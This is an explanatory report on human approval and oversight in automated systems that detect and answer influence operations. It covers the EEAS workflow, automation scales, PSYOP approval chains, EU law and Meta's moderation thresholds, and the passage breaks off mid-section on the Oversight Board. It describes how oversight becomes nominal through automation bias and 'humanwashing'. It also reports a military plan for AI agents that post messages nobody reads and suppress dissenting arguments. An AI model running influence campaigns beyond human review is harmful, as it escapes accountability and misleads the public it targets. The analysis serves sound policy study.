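# Human decision points and situation reports in automated responses to influence operations

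## What are these systems, and what does it mean for a person to decide?

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change what an audience believes or does, often with the source hidden. Armed forces, governments and online platforms use software to find such operations. Some of these programs, called influence-response systems, also summarise what they find, propose a response and, where their owners permit, carry it out. The response may range from a note to a colleague to a public accusation against another state.

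Most organisations that run these systems say that a person must decide before certain steps, partly because of legal responsibility and the damage a public mistake could do. A decision point is a step at which the process stops until a named person approves, changes or refuses the system's proposal. How much control this gives the person depends on where the decision point falls in the process and what they know when they reach it.

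In a hypothetical case, a forged video spreads online that seems to show an allied warship firing on a passenger ferry. A government's influence-response system detects the video and recommends a public rebuttal, and a duty officer has to approve or reject the recommendation.

Forgeries of this kind are now routine. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the European Union's diplomatic service, tracks what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). It detected 540 incidents in 2025, across some 10,500 websites and social media channels (EEAS, 2026). The perpetrators used AI tools in 147 of them (27%), up from 41 the year before. These figures are a poor guide to the worldwide total because they reflect where EEAS chose to look. EEAS defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour", so a government will often have no legal ground for ordering the removal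 of a campaign's content. The test is manipulation, so a campaign can qualify even if much of its content is true.

### From a cluster of posts to a public rebuttal

EEAS (2024) gives the fullest public account of the steps in between, a workflow that runs from monitoring to response and back again. EEAS wrote it for teams of analysts, but software would take over the same steps.

Software first gathers posts, videos and articles from a set of channels that somebody chose beforehand. In the EEAS workflow, that choice is based on an earlier risk assessment. If the ferry video starts on a channel outside that set, the system will find it late or miss it.

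Detection then picks out a suspicious cluster. In the ferry case, this might be several dozen accounts that posted the clip within minutes of each other under nearly identical captions. The evidence so far concerns coordination, and nobody has checked whether the warship fired. Since no team can investigate every cluster, EEAS places triage at this stage, where a matrix of indicators, such as severity and the likely course of the incident, determines which cases deserve more work.

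Characterisation is the slow part. Analysts, or software in their place, establish where the clip first appeared, who spread it, what techniques they used and which audience they targeted. They record the answers in a shared vocabulary, such as DISARM, an open catalogue that gives each manipulation technique a code, so that other organisations can use them. EEAS points out that public sources can show that a network of websites is publishing in coordination, but linking the network to an actor may require cybersecurity data or classified material. For the ferry video, the decisive fact is the ship's position that night, which is probably recorded in a naval log.

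The harm assessment includes two estimates that are easy to confuse: what the video will do if no one responds, and what the response itself will do. EEAS puts the second immediately before the choice of response. A video with four thousand views may be dangerous in a port city with a large ferry workforce, and more dangerous once a minister has denied it on television.

After that, a person chooses a response, and a person or a system releases it. The last step is to measure the effect and use the lessons in the next round of monitoring. Measurement is the weakest step. The non-profit EU DisinfoLab publishes a template for recording countermeasures, and EU DisinfoLab's *Part 3* (2026) lists five possible effects, none of which is that fewer people believed the claim: greater awareness of the threat, damage to the attacker's capabilities, further actions by either side, stronger attribution,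 and deterrence.

### What the system can recommend

EEAS sorts the responses available during an incident by aim: ignore it, contain its spread, minimise the visibility of content already published, or redirect attention to reliable information. EU DisinfoLab sorts countermeasures by mechanism, into six classes that range from exposure and takedowns to sanctions and media literacy. For a person about to approve a response, the consequences of a mistake are more pressing than its aim or mechanism. The table lists the main options in rough order of consequence.

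| Response | In the ferry case | If it proves mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Keep watching the clip and stay silent | The officer can change course at any time, but the lost hours are gone |
| Alert partners | Send the analysis to allies, platforms and newsrooms | The sender can correct it, since the recipients are known |
| Label or remove | A platform attaches a warning or takes the clip down | The platform can restore the post, though not the audience it missed |
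| Correct publicly | The ministry states that the ship was elsewhere | The ministry can retract, at a cost to its credibility |
| Expose the actor | The government names the state or firm behind the accounts | A withdrawal does not repair the diplomatic damage |
| Send counter-messages | The government or its armed forces address the video's audience directly | Nobody can recall a message that people have read and passed on |

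The order is rough, because a platform that removes an authentic eyewitness video of an attack may do more harm than a ministry that issues a careful statement.

Doing nothing is a better option than its place at the top of the table suggests. EEAS warned in 2024 that directly confronting manipulated information can increase the damage. It added that the makers of AI-generated fakes may want press coverage, because it brings an obscure clip to a wide audience. EEAS also judged much of the AI-generated material from 2025 to be of low quality, with little organic engagement. A system that rebuts every forgery it detects would therefore bring some of them attention they had not attracted on their own.

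For responses further down the table, the officer needs more evidence and other people's cooperation. EEAS would reserve removal for illegal content or cases with strong signs of manipulation, such as coordinated fake accounts. Platforms usually remove content under their own terms of service, so a ministry's system can only draft a request. Exposing the actor requires knowing who it is, and EEAS attributed only 35% of its 2025 incidents, 29% to Russia and 6% to China. Sanctions, the step after exposure, need the unanimous agreement of the member states in the European Union, so software will not soon be issuing them by itself. The practical argument over human decision points is about the middle of the table, where responses are quick to release and awkward to take back.

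### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each one to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so readers can tell little about what the duty officer does from the word "automated" alone.

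In the chain above, collection is gathering, while detection, characterisation and the harm assessment are analysis. The choice and the release come next, and measuring the effect starts the gathering again. Suppose the ministry's system collects posts with no human help, does most of the analysis and ranks the rebuttal first among three possible responses, but cannot publish anything. Suppose also that a second ministry's analysts read the posts themselves, but once they tag a clip as forged, software publishes a standard correction within seconds. Both ministries could truthfully describe their systems as partly automated, but the systems would fail in quite different ways.

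The four functions also depend on each other. The officer in the first ministry has full control over release, but she sees only the posts the machine selected. If the detection software grouped real passengers' accounts with the fake ones, she couldn't tell from a ranked list of responses.

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a finer, ten-level scale for choosing and acting. Three of its levels matter most here. At level five, the machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level seven, it acts first and informs the person afterwards. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels. Critics object that a single scale from manual to automatic wrongly treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. For example, software that retrieves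 the ship's logged position in ten seconds gives the officer more control over the rebuttal.

The familiar loop terms describe the same scale more coarsely. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take the step until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it takes the step unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it takes the step and no person has a say. For example, if the duty officer falls asleep while she is in the loop, no rebuttal appears. If she is on the loop, the rebuttal goes out unless a colleague wakes her in time and she stops it. If she is out of the loop, it goes out whether or not anyone wakes her.

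These terms owe much of their popularity to the debate over autonomous weapons, where their boundaries were disputed from early on. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* described an on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force under an operator who can override it, but still classed some of these weapons as "fully autonomous" because their supervision was so limited. The United States Department of Defense's directive has a separate term for "human-supervised" weapons but also counts them as autonomous weapon systems, as Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) noted in a 2013 review. A weapon with an attentive supervisor is therefore autonomous under the directive but not "fully autonomous" as Human Rights Watch uses the term.

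The point about inadequate supervision also applies to messages, though neither text discusses them. An officer with a veto over several hundred outgoing corrections an hour is formally on the loop but cannot meaningfully supervise them.

### What the person has to know

The power to approve is of little use to someone who does not understand the case. Researchers on aviation and other high-stakes work call this understanding "situation awareness". The standard account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next.

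For the duty officer, perceiving means knowing that the clip exists, when the accounts posted it and where the ship was. Understanding means recognizing that these facts indicate a coordinated forgery rather than a frightened passenger's mistake. Projection means estimating how the story will have developed by the next morning, with and without a rebuttal. Her choice between silence and rebuttal depends mostly on that projection, and a dashboard can show her plenty of facts without giving her any basis for making it.

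Automation can reduce this awareness even as it improves the data. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the problem to early work on computerised aircraft, where information began to go to the machine instead of the human. The operator then lost track of the situation while keeping full formal authority.

A person who has lost track tends to rely on the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when contrary evidence is at hand, and it produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. Suppose the footage were real but the system had labelled it a forgery. An officer who approved the rebuttal despite having the ship's log open in another window would have committed her government to denying a true event. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when nobody looks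 for a second version of the clip circulating in a language that the detector handles badly. Experimenters have measured how often people make these errors, mostly in other lines of work.

Rubber-stamping is approving without checking the evidence, usually for lack of time. In automation bias, by contrast, the reviewer looks at the evidence but gives the machine's output too much weight. More time may therefore reduce rubber-stamping but do little about automation bias.

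### The trouble with the word "loop"

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. In the circuit that Sheridan drew for remotely operated machines, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to actuators, and the sensors register what the actuators have done. A person at the controls is literally inside the loop, because she acts, sees the result and corrects.

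Wilson and colleagues argue that decision-making systems lack the closed circuit that the word "loop" implies. Information comes in from many sources and a decision comes out, but nobody expects the outcome to be sent back to each source. They also think the word blurs two relationships. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means giving her information, normally without expecting her to act on it, whereas a person in a control loop is expected by default to make decisions that change what happens. An organisation can move from one meaning to the other without noticing. If a duty officer receives a copy of every rebuttal, she is only being kept informed, but a spokesman may tell parliament in good faith that there is a human in the loop.

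They call this humanwashing, after greenwashing, meaning language that puts a system in the best light without disclosing what the person in it can do. They cite Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms and argued in 2022 that human oversight policies can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame for the harm. They allow one exception, interactive machine learning, where people correct a model's outputs and the model improves, which is a true loop. But that loop is for training, so analysts' corrections could improve next month's detector without stopping tonight's rebuttal.

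*Humanwashing* presents an argument, and the surveys and fieldwork that would show what people "in the loop" do all day are still only planned. Its claim about the missing return path also fits influence-response systems imperfectly, because these systems measure the effect of a response and feed the result back into monitoring. However, that feedback arrives after release and may go only to the analysts, not to the officer who approved the message, so she cannot steer by it as a pilot steers by the horizon. The terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" are still useful shorthand for what happens when the person does nothing, but they don't indicate whether the person could have judged the case.

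Wilson and colleagues would want a fuller description of the human role to state who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. For influence operations, it should also state how much time they have, because a false story can have most of its effect in an afternoon.

For the ferry video, a description like this would replace "a human is in the loop for all public responses". The duty officer at the ministry decides whether to publish the rebuttal. She sees the clip, the earliest posts, the ship's logged position, and the system's confidence along with its reasons. She can approve the draft, rewrite it, refuse it, or send it back for more evidence, and she can refuse without anyone else's consent. She has forty minutes, with no other case waiting. If she has not answered by then, the draft goes to her deputy and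 nothing is published.

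## Why do armed forces keep a person between the machine and the message?

A military unit would need more than a duty officer's approval to answer the ferry video. In the United States, messages that the armed forces send to influence foreign audiences are psychological operations (PSYOP), and a commander needs authority from the Secretary of Defense to conduct them. The Secretary delegates that authority in stages, with conditions. Software that wrote and posted messages would exercise the same authority, so most of the military's reasons for keeping a person in the process predate the software.

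From 2010 the Pentagon called this work military information support operations (MISO), and many of its rules still carry that title. The Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) restored the older name and made the two interchangeable. (The Department of War is the Department of Defense under its new name.)

### How a PSYOP message gets approved

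The joint doctrine publication *Military Information Support Operations* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2014) describes the approval process. It was still current in December 2022, when its replacement existed only in draft, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2022).

1. Planners at a combatant command, typically the headquarters for US forces in one region, write a programme. It names the objectives, the foreign audiences, the themes to stress and to avoid, the permitted media, and who may approve individual messages. It also settles whether the United States will acknowledge the messages at once, later or not at all.
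2. The command sends the programme through the Joint Staff to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where officials consult other departments. The Secretary normally approves it as part of the command's wider plan. The Under Secretary for Policy approves programmes that stand alone.
3. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues an execute order with the Secretary's approval. Until then the command has an approved programme but no permission to act. The order also delegates the authority to approve messages, and the regional commander may pass it further down within the Secretary's limits.
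4. A PSYOP unit studies one of the listed audiences and designs a series, meaning all the messages and actions intended to move that audience toward one objective. It tests whether the audience understands and accepts the argument.
5. The unit's commander reviews the series and sends it through the staff to the officer with delegated authority. Production cannot begin until that officer approves.
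6. The unit produces and delivers the messages, then looks for changes in the audience's behaviour.

If a programme already covers dockworkers in the port where the ferry video is spreading, and its themes include the conduct of allied forces, a commander in the field might approve a rebuttal without consulting Washington. If the programme omits the dockworkers, he cannot add them, because only the official who approved the programme may change it. Answering the same video could therefore take hours or weeks, depending on which audiences and themes were written into the programme months earlier.

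Officials in Washington set limits on messaging, and a commander approves content within them. Proposals for faster messaging mostly keep the limits but require fewer approvals for content.

Because the warship in the video belongs to an ally, the response might also involve a coalition headquarters. Even then, American messages usually go through American channels. A foreign commander may approve a series that US forces develop for the coalition, but only if the Secretary agrees to delegate that power.

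### What the approvals protect

Some of the reasons are legal, and acknowledgement is the clearest example. Under Title 50 of the United States Code, an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad is covert action if the government intends to hide its role. Only a presidential finding can authorise it. The statute exempts traditional military activities, so somebody has to judge whether the exemption covers an unacknowledged message. The Chairman's standing instruction on MISO does not authorise covert messaging. If an automated system switched to unmarked accounts because their posts travelled further than those from the navy's own account, its commander might be conducting covert action without a finding.

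The Joint Chiefs of Staff list further constraints for planners to check with a staff lawyer, including copyright, broadcasting rules, agreements with host countries and the law of war's ban on perfidy. A program can screen for some of these, but it is harder to automate the judgment of whether a fabricated surrender notice counts as perfidy.

PSYOP is by definition directed at foreigners. When the same units help after a disaster at home, the doctrine classes the work as civil authority information support, and the civilian agency in charge supplies the themes and approves every product. As Biddle noted in *Pentagon Document* (2025), an article for The Intercept, law and Pentagon policy generally prohibit military propaganda aimed at Americans, but the internet makes this hard to guarantee. An English-language rebuttal of the ferry video would reach Americans within minutes, no matter who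 had approved it. The prohibition on domestic propaganda is a good argument for human control over the choice of audience, language and platform, but a weaker one for having an officer read each post.

Messages can also conflict with diplomacy or with other military operations. In peacetime the ambassador may restrict PSYOP in the country where she serves, and some programmes require her agreement before any message is sent. Planners also have to reconcile the messages with public affairs, military deception, electronic warfare and operational security. For the ferry video, the obvious rebuttal is the ship's logged position. If the navy wants to keep that position secret, publishing the log would refute the forgery but also expose the mission. A system that reads only social media would not have this information, and giving it access to the classified plan would create other problems.

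In Guatemala in 2012, a small US team helped produce five radio messages about joint operations against drug traffickers and to counter a rumour that American troops had come to invade. Their main theme was that the two governments were working together, so a message that misdescribed the relationship could have strengthened the rumour. According to the doctrine, the broadcasts had positive effects within weeks, but this is the military's own account and it cites no independent evaluation.

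Any message that accuses someone risks escalation. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the National Defense University, that the risk grows when commanders act on incomplete data, or on data that the system has validated against its own earlier outputs. For example, software might blame the wrong government for the ferry video. If that government issued an angry denial and its supporters repeated it, the software could count the burst of similar posts as further evidence of coordination. An officer who knew the government's press office might recognise an ordinary denial. Human review could also guard against an adversary who stages a fake campaign to provoke an automatic accusation.

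Annett and Giordano write about military AI in general and report no cases, so their essay explains how a loop of this kind could form but not how often one does. The EEAS attribution figures provide better evidence that naming the right actor is difficult.

Military writers treat accountability as the least negotiable reason. In *Automating OIE with Large Language Models*, Air Force officers Sferrella, Conger and Masick argue for much more automation of operations in the information environment (OIE). But they still want a human approver to remain responsible, especially where a message could lead to violence, because the law cannot meaningfully hold software culpable. They had the language models of 2023 in mind, so their complaints about factual errors may become outdated, but their point about culpability does not depend on how good the model is.

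Signing off on a message establishes only who is formally responsible for it. Annett and Giordano describe how the human moves from deciding to supervising as the system takes over ranking and filtering information. Authority then spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and it becomes harder to say whose judgement produced the result. If the ferry rebuttal turned out to be false, the officer who approved it would bear disciplinary responsibility, but the people who chose which evidence she saw might have contributed more to the error.

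### The weapons directive does not reach messages

The current version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies only to weapon systems and excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms. Software that drafts and posts a rebuttal is not a weapon system in any ordinary sense, and it would also be exempt if it were classed as a cyberspace capability. Writers on military AI nonetheless often cite the directive as the source of a general requirement for human control. Annett and Giordano, for example, describe it as a mandate for human involvement in all operational use of AI systems.

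The directive covers "non-kinetic" force only when it comes from a weapon system, so the term does not extend the directive to persuasion.

Even for weapons, the department does not require a human in the loop. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CSIS noted the lack of a human-in-the-loop requirement in the 2012 version of the directive in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, adding that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy. The directive does require senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not require an equivalent review for messaging systems.

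The rules that govern messaging are the PSYOP approvals described above and the covert-action statute. The main policy document is the Department of Defense's *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016), a controlled instruction that the department does not post publicly. Outsiders can therefore see the outline of the approval system in the 2014 doctrine but not the policy behind it.

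The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, also apply, because they cover its AI capabilities in general. The principles require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for what the systems do, but they do not specify which messages an officer must read. Personnel must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

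### Missing standards at the web operations centre

Much of the military's internet messaging runs through the Joint MISO Web Operations Center. US Special Operations Command funds the centre, which opened in 2018 and houses teams from several combatant commands. If approval rules were working well online, one would expect to see it there.

The public summary of the DoD Inspector General's classified *Evaluation of U.S. Special Operations Command's Joint Military Information Support Operations Web* (2023) concluded that the centre met commanders' basic needs but had no set of standards for conducting web operations and no means of enforcing any. It attributed this to senior Pentagon offices, which had not provided sufficient policy or proactive oversight. No body had enough authority to check whether the teams were complying.

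The inspectors recommended that the Under Secretary for Policy set parameters for operations that the United States does not acknowledge, and create a quality-assurance process for those operations and for message series, which suggests they thought these controls were lacking. The Under Secretary agreed but did not specify any planned actions, so the inspectors marked the recommendations unresolved at publication. A third office did not reply to the recommendation addressed to it.

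An earlier advisory from the DoD Inspector General suggests how this came about. In late 2022, nine of the 17 actions needed to bring the centre to full capability were unfinished. The centre's core staff had not begun a planned handbook on internet operations because it was short of people. The organisation jointly responsible for the handbook had not been tracking the task and asked the inspectors for a copy of the document that assigned it.

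The public summary weakens the assumption that a formal approval chain guarantees careful review, though it does not report that anyone released an unlawful or unapproved message. An officer at the centre might have had full authority to approve a series on the ferry video but no common standard to judge it by. The summary also reports that the centre lacked some of what it needed to operate nonstop. A message that arrives when nobody is on shift will wait until morning, even if the approval process is simple.

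### The case for fewer approvals

Some officers think the approval chain does more harm than the mistakes it prevents. In Small Wars Journal's *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (2026), Colonel John Wilcox, an active-duty Army civil affairs officer, imagines a case similar to the ferry video. A deepfake shows an allied commander committing a war crime. Three million people have watched it, and mainstream outlets are picking it up. An operator has a truthful exposé ready to publish, but the request has been waiting more than 72 hours for a legal review designed for air strikes, and riots start before the approval arrives.

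Wilcox argues that an approval system of this kind records only one kind of error. Investigators can find out who signed a bad message, but if an officer releases nothing and a false story becomes accepted as fact, her failure goes unrecorded, even though it may be just as deadly. Staff officers therefore sensibly add reviews. Wilcox thinks many of these reviews have no basis in law or policy and survive because someone found them in a doctrinal pamphlet "over a decade old". Meanwhile, an adversary can generate thousands of versions of a lie for pennies.

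He would replace permission with guardrails that commanders set in advance. Practitioners would act freely within them, treating the risk of doing nothing as greater than the risk of acting imperfectly. A PSYOP programme already sets guardrails on audience, theme and attribution, so the change would only be to stop asking for approval again for each series.

Sferrella and colleagues, working inside the Air Force, report a similar delay. They say a standard operation takes months and bureaucracy makes it virtually impossible to plan and carry one out within 24 hours. They would let a commander authorise automated approvals for particular tactical tasks with clear limits, though they prefer delegating to trained people over complete automation.

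US Special Operations Command has gone further, at least in its plans. Biddle obtained a list of technologies that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. One entry is for agentic AI, software that pursues a goal through many steps with little instruction, to increase the scale of influence operations. The command argues that the information environment "moves too fast" for service members to engage an online audience adequately, and it says it hopes to "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". The list also mentions suppressing dissenting arguments.

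The argument from speed is hard to rebut for live conversation. If ten thousand people are discussing the ferry in comment threads, no staff can approve ten thousand replies before the threads go quiet. The military must either stay out of those conversations or let messages go out that nobody has read.

This argument is less convincing for a single public rebuttal. In Wilcox's scene the exposé is finished, and a lawyer could presumably read it in an hour. The other 71 hours are waiting time, which the armed forces could shorten with more reviewers, further delegation or a lawyer in the same room. Wilcox recommends seating lawyers, intelligence staff and PSYOP officers together. The 2014 doctrine also calls for an "uncomplicated, rapid" approval process and describes an aircraft in Afghanistan that diverted from a routine broadcast to transmit on insurgents' command frequency during a firefight.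 The 72 hours come from an illustration, and neither Wilcox nor Sferrella and colleagues present records of how long approvals take or where the time goes, so it is unclear whether the delay comes from human judgement or from the paperwork around it.

Wilcox's rule that inaction is the greater risk is also hard to reconcile with the EEAS warning about publicising obscure fakes. A unit that followed the rule strictly would answer some videos that were about to disappear.

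The Army is meanwhile trying to improve its people as well as the process. *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (Wasickanin, 2026) describes a new PSYOP course, which graduated its first class of 44 in April 2026, and justifies it by the same fear that adversaries are outmanoeuvring the United States.

### What "human oversight" commits the command to

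When Biddle asked about the wish list, Special Operations Command's spokesman, Dan Lessard, replied that the command develops and uses all its AI under the Pentagon's Responsible AI framework. He said the framework ensures accountability "by requiring human oversight and decision-making". He also said the command's internet operations do not target the American public.

That sentence fits at least three ways of answering the ferry video:

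- An officer reads and approves every post before it appears.
- An officer approves a series about the ferry, and software agents write and post hundreds of variants of it.
- A commander approves an audience, some themes and a list of forbidden claims. Agents then argue with people online for a month while a supervisor watches a dashboard.

Each case involves human oversight and a human decision. In the last case, nobody has read the message a given dockworker receives, and the supervisor's main power is to switch the agents off. That power would satisfy the ethical principle about deactivating a system, and a commander could defend a decision he made a month earlier as an "appropriate" level of judgement.

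The PSYOP approval rules are stricter. They were written for leaflets and radio scripts, and they are currently the main constraint on agentic messaging. If an officer must approve the series before production begins, it is difficult to use agents that compose replies on the spot, unless the department treats the commander's list of limits as the series. Wilcox's complaint that staff officers mistake doctrine for law would not remove the requirement, because the Chairman's standing instruction also sets out how to approve programmes and series.

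The department can revise those rules, and in its December 2025 memorandum it ordered changes to the main MISO instruction as part of a renaming due to be completed by the end of September 2026. The stated purpose was consistency with the new name, and the memorandum does not mention automation or the standards that the Inspector General found missing.

Outside government, supporters of agentic messaging are no more exact. In *Channeling Augustus*, a 2025 commentary for CSIS, Yayboke wants agents to find sources, track an adversary's online conversations, suggest when to send messages and write some of them. He calls for "multiple points of control in the loop" and no domestic use, but does not say where the points should go. He is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in their placement.

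### Agents in cyber operations and targeting

Practice elsewhere in the US military gives some idea of how commanders extend autonomy when they control the pace. Army Cyber Command began building a workforce of AI agents in April 2026, starting with a few roles such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. In October its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that his headquarters reviews the agents' work daily, retrains them when necessary and decides task by task what they may do alone. MeriTalk (2026) quoted him as saying that, for now, a human stays in the loop on "all work".

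According to the same report, the Army's Project Griffin aims to develop software that detects malicious activity on Army networks and responds to it by itself, within parameters that a human operator has set. Wilcox wants the same arrangement for messages. More than 100 companies submitted proposals for Project Griffin, and the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said he expected to announce the first two awards on 16 October.

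Agent Network, an agentic targeting tool, is meant to offer commanders new options in seconds. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported that concerns persisted about the power and governance of such agents. The commander still makes the choice, at least formally, but the tool produces options faster than anyone can examine them. Annett and Giordano expect commanders to start deferring to the machine under that condition.

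Eubank's method may not transfer well to messaging, which none of this evidence covers. He can hand a task to an agent because his staff can check the results. When an agent blocks the wrong connection on an Army network, somebody notices, restores it and corrects the agent, often the same day. But if an agent sends dockworkers a clumsy denial about the ferry, some of them may trust the navy less, and the unit might learn of it from a survey months later or never. A commander who wanted to expand a messaging agent's freedom in small steps would have little evidence of whether the last step had been a mistake.

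## Why do civilian authorities and platforms keep human review?

Civilian authorities and platforms keep human review mainly because of how a mistake would affect their own public, and European law now requires it for some tools. American PSYOP units generally may not address their own public, but a ministry or a platform usually has to. A platform that deletes the ferry video may also delete posts by passengers, reporters and people pointing out that the clip is fake. If a ministry rebuts the video, its own voters read the rebuttal.

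### What a mistake costs

Platforms look for rule-breaking posts with classifiers, programs that score how likely a post is to break a rule. A classifier can recognise the ferry clip in thousands of copies, but it is less reliable at identifying why somebody posted it. The forger uploads the clip to deceive, a fact-checker uploads it to point out the edits, and a passenger elsewhere may upload similar-looking footage of a real attack. A platform that removes the fact-checker's or the passenger's post silences lawful speech, often in the few hours when it matters most. A reviewer who reads the captions can usually tell these posts apart if she knows the language and has time.

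A wrong official rebuttal can publicize an obscure claim, as EEAS warned, and it can also discredit the office that issued it. In early 2018, three Dutch media outlets went to court because EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's public database of pro-Kremlin disinformation, had listed their articles. EUvsDisinfo withdrew the entries, but the lower house of the Dutch parliament still voted to press for its closure. The case suggests that a few errors can be enough for opponents to question whether a public authority should exist. It is not evidence that human review prevents errors, because people had compiled the entries.

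Automated replies from a state to its own citizens would raise a problem of legitimacy even if they contained no mistakes. Software that replied to every dockworker who mentioned the ferry could outnumber the people in the conversation, and the ministry would end up with a list of those who had doubted it. Parliament can question a minister about a statement she made, but it can do much less about ten thousand statements that nobody in her ministry read. This objection is strongest against automated conversation with individuals and weaker against a single published correction, which journalists and opposition politicians can read and dispute.

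### Where European law requires a person

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, lets users complain when a platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means" (text as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

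This duty starts only after the removal. Software may take down the ferry clip, and the fact-checker's post with it, without anyone looking at either. A person has to be involved only if the fact-checker complains, and even then "supervision" may not require a person to decide her case. An employee who samples a few hundred automated decisions a day might satisfy the wording of the duty, though perhaps not its purpose.

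The EU AI Act's main rule on human oversight covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article doesn't specify a number of reviewers for any other use, including attributing an influence campaign to a government.

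An authority would struggle to check whether an overseer is aware of her own automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are still no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer recognises the bias. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The company that built the ministry's system may warn about over-reliance in its manual, but it does not decide how many cases the duty officer handles in a night.

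Few influence-response systems will count as high-risk. The closest category, which SpringLex reproduces from Annex III of the Act, covers AI "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output the public does not see directly. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in early September 2026, when the European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) commented on them. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes a chatbot that argues with voters to win support for a candidate or policy as high-risk, but not a neutral chatbot that tells people where to vote or software that drafts campaign material for a party to review and deliver.

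Suppose the ferry video appears a week before a referendum on letting the allied navy use the port. A government chatbot built to win voters over to the navy's side would probably be high-risk. Software that finds fake accounts and reports them to the duty officer, or drafts a rebuttal for her to approve, probably would not be. This is odd, because an officer who approves a machine's drafts all day is especially exposed to automation bias. Her review of the software's output before it reaches the public helps keep the software out of the high-risk category, so Article 14 does not protect her.

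Adding a human reviewer does not always exempt a provider from the rules. If a system already falls within a high-risk category, the provider cannot call it low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", according to the draft guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

Article 50 of the Act is more relevant to an ordinary rebuttal. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine wrote it. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A ministry may therefore publish an unreviewed rebuttal of the ferry video if it labels the text as AI-generated, but most press offices would be reluctant to add that label.

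None of this applies to systems that a state uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as the Act is quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so a private contractor's software can qualify. A system that a defence ministry shares with a health ministry should stay within the Act because of the word "exclusively". It is harder to classify a system that an interior ministry uses to watch for riots over the ferry, because national security and public security are difficult to tell apart, as a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog notes.

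An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the delay does not apply to most of the transparency duties. The Omnibus did not change the DSA's complaint rule.

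| Tool | What the law requires of people | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Platform software that removes posts or suspends accounts | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints (DSA, Article 20) | August 2023 for the largest platforms, February 2024 for most others |
| Software that writes public rebuttals | A person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility, or the publisher discloses the AI's role (AI Act, Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
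| A chatbot meant to sway voters | Overseers can understand, override and stop it (AI Act, Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that only detects campaigns and reports on them | Usually nothing under these articles | – |
| Systems solely for military, defence or national security use | Nothing under the AI Act | – |

### Meta's removals after 7 October 2023

Platforms set thresholds for acting on the score a classifier gives a post. The software leaves up posts that score below the lower threshold, removes those above the higher one, and may send those in between to a human reviewer. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lowered the score needed for automatic removal of content from Israel and Gaza. According to the Oversight Board, the change covered Meta's policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying. Meta wanted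 to miss fewer harmful posts during a surge that might overwhelm its reviewers, and it accepted that its software would remove more legitimate ones.

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation, and the Board's rulings bind the company. In December 2023, the Board decided two cases from this period. They were its first expedited decisions, and a panel of five made each one.

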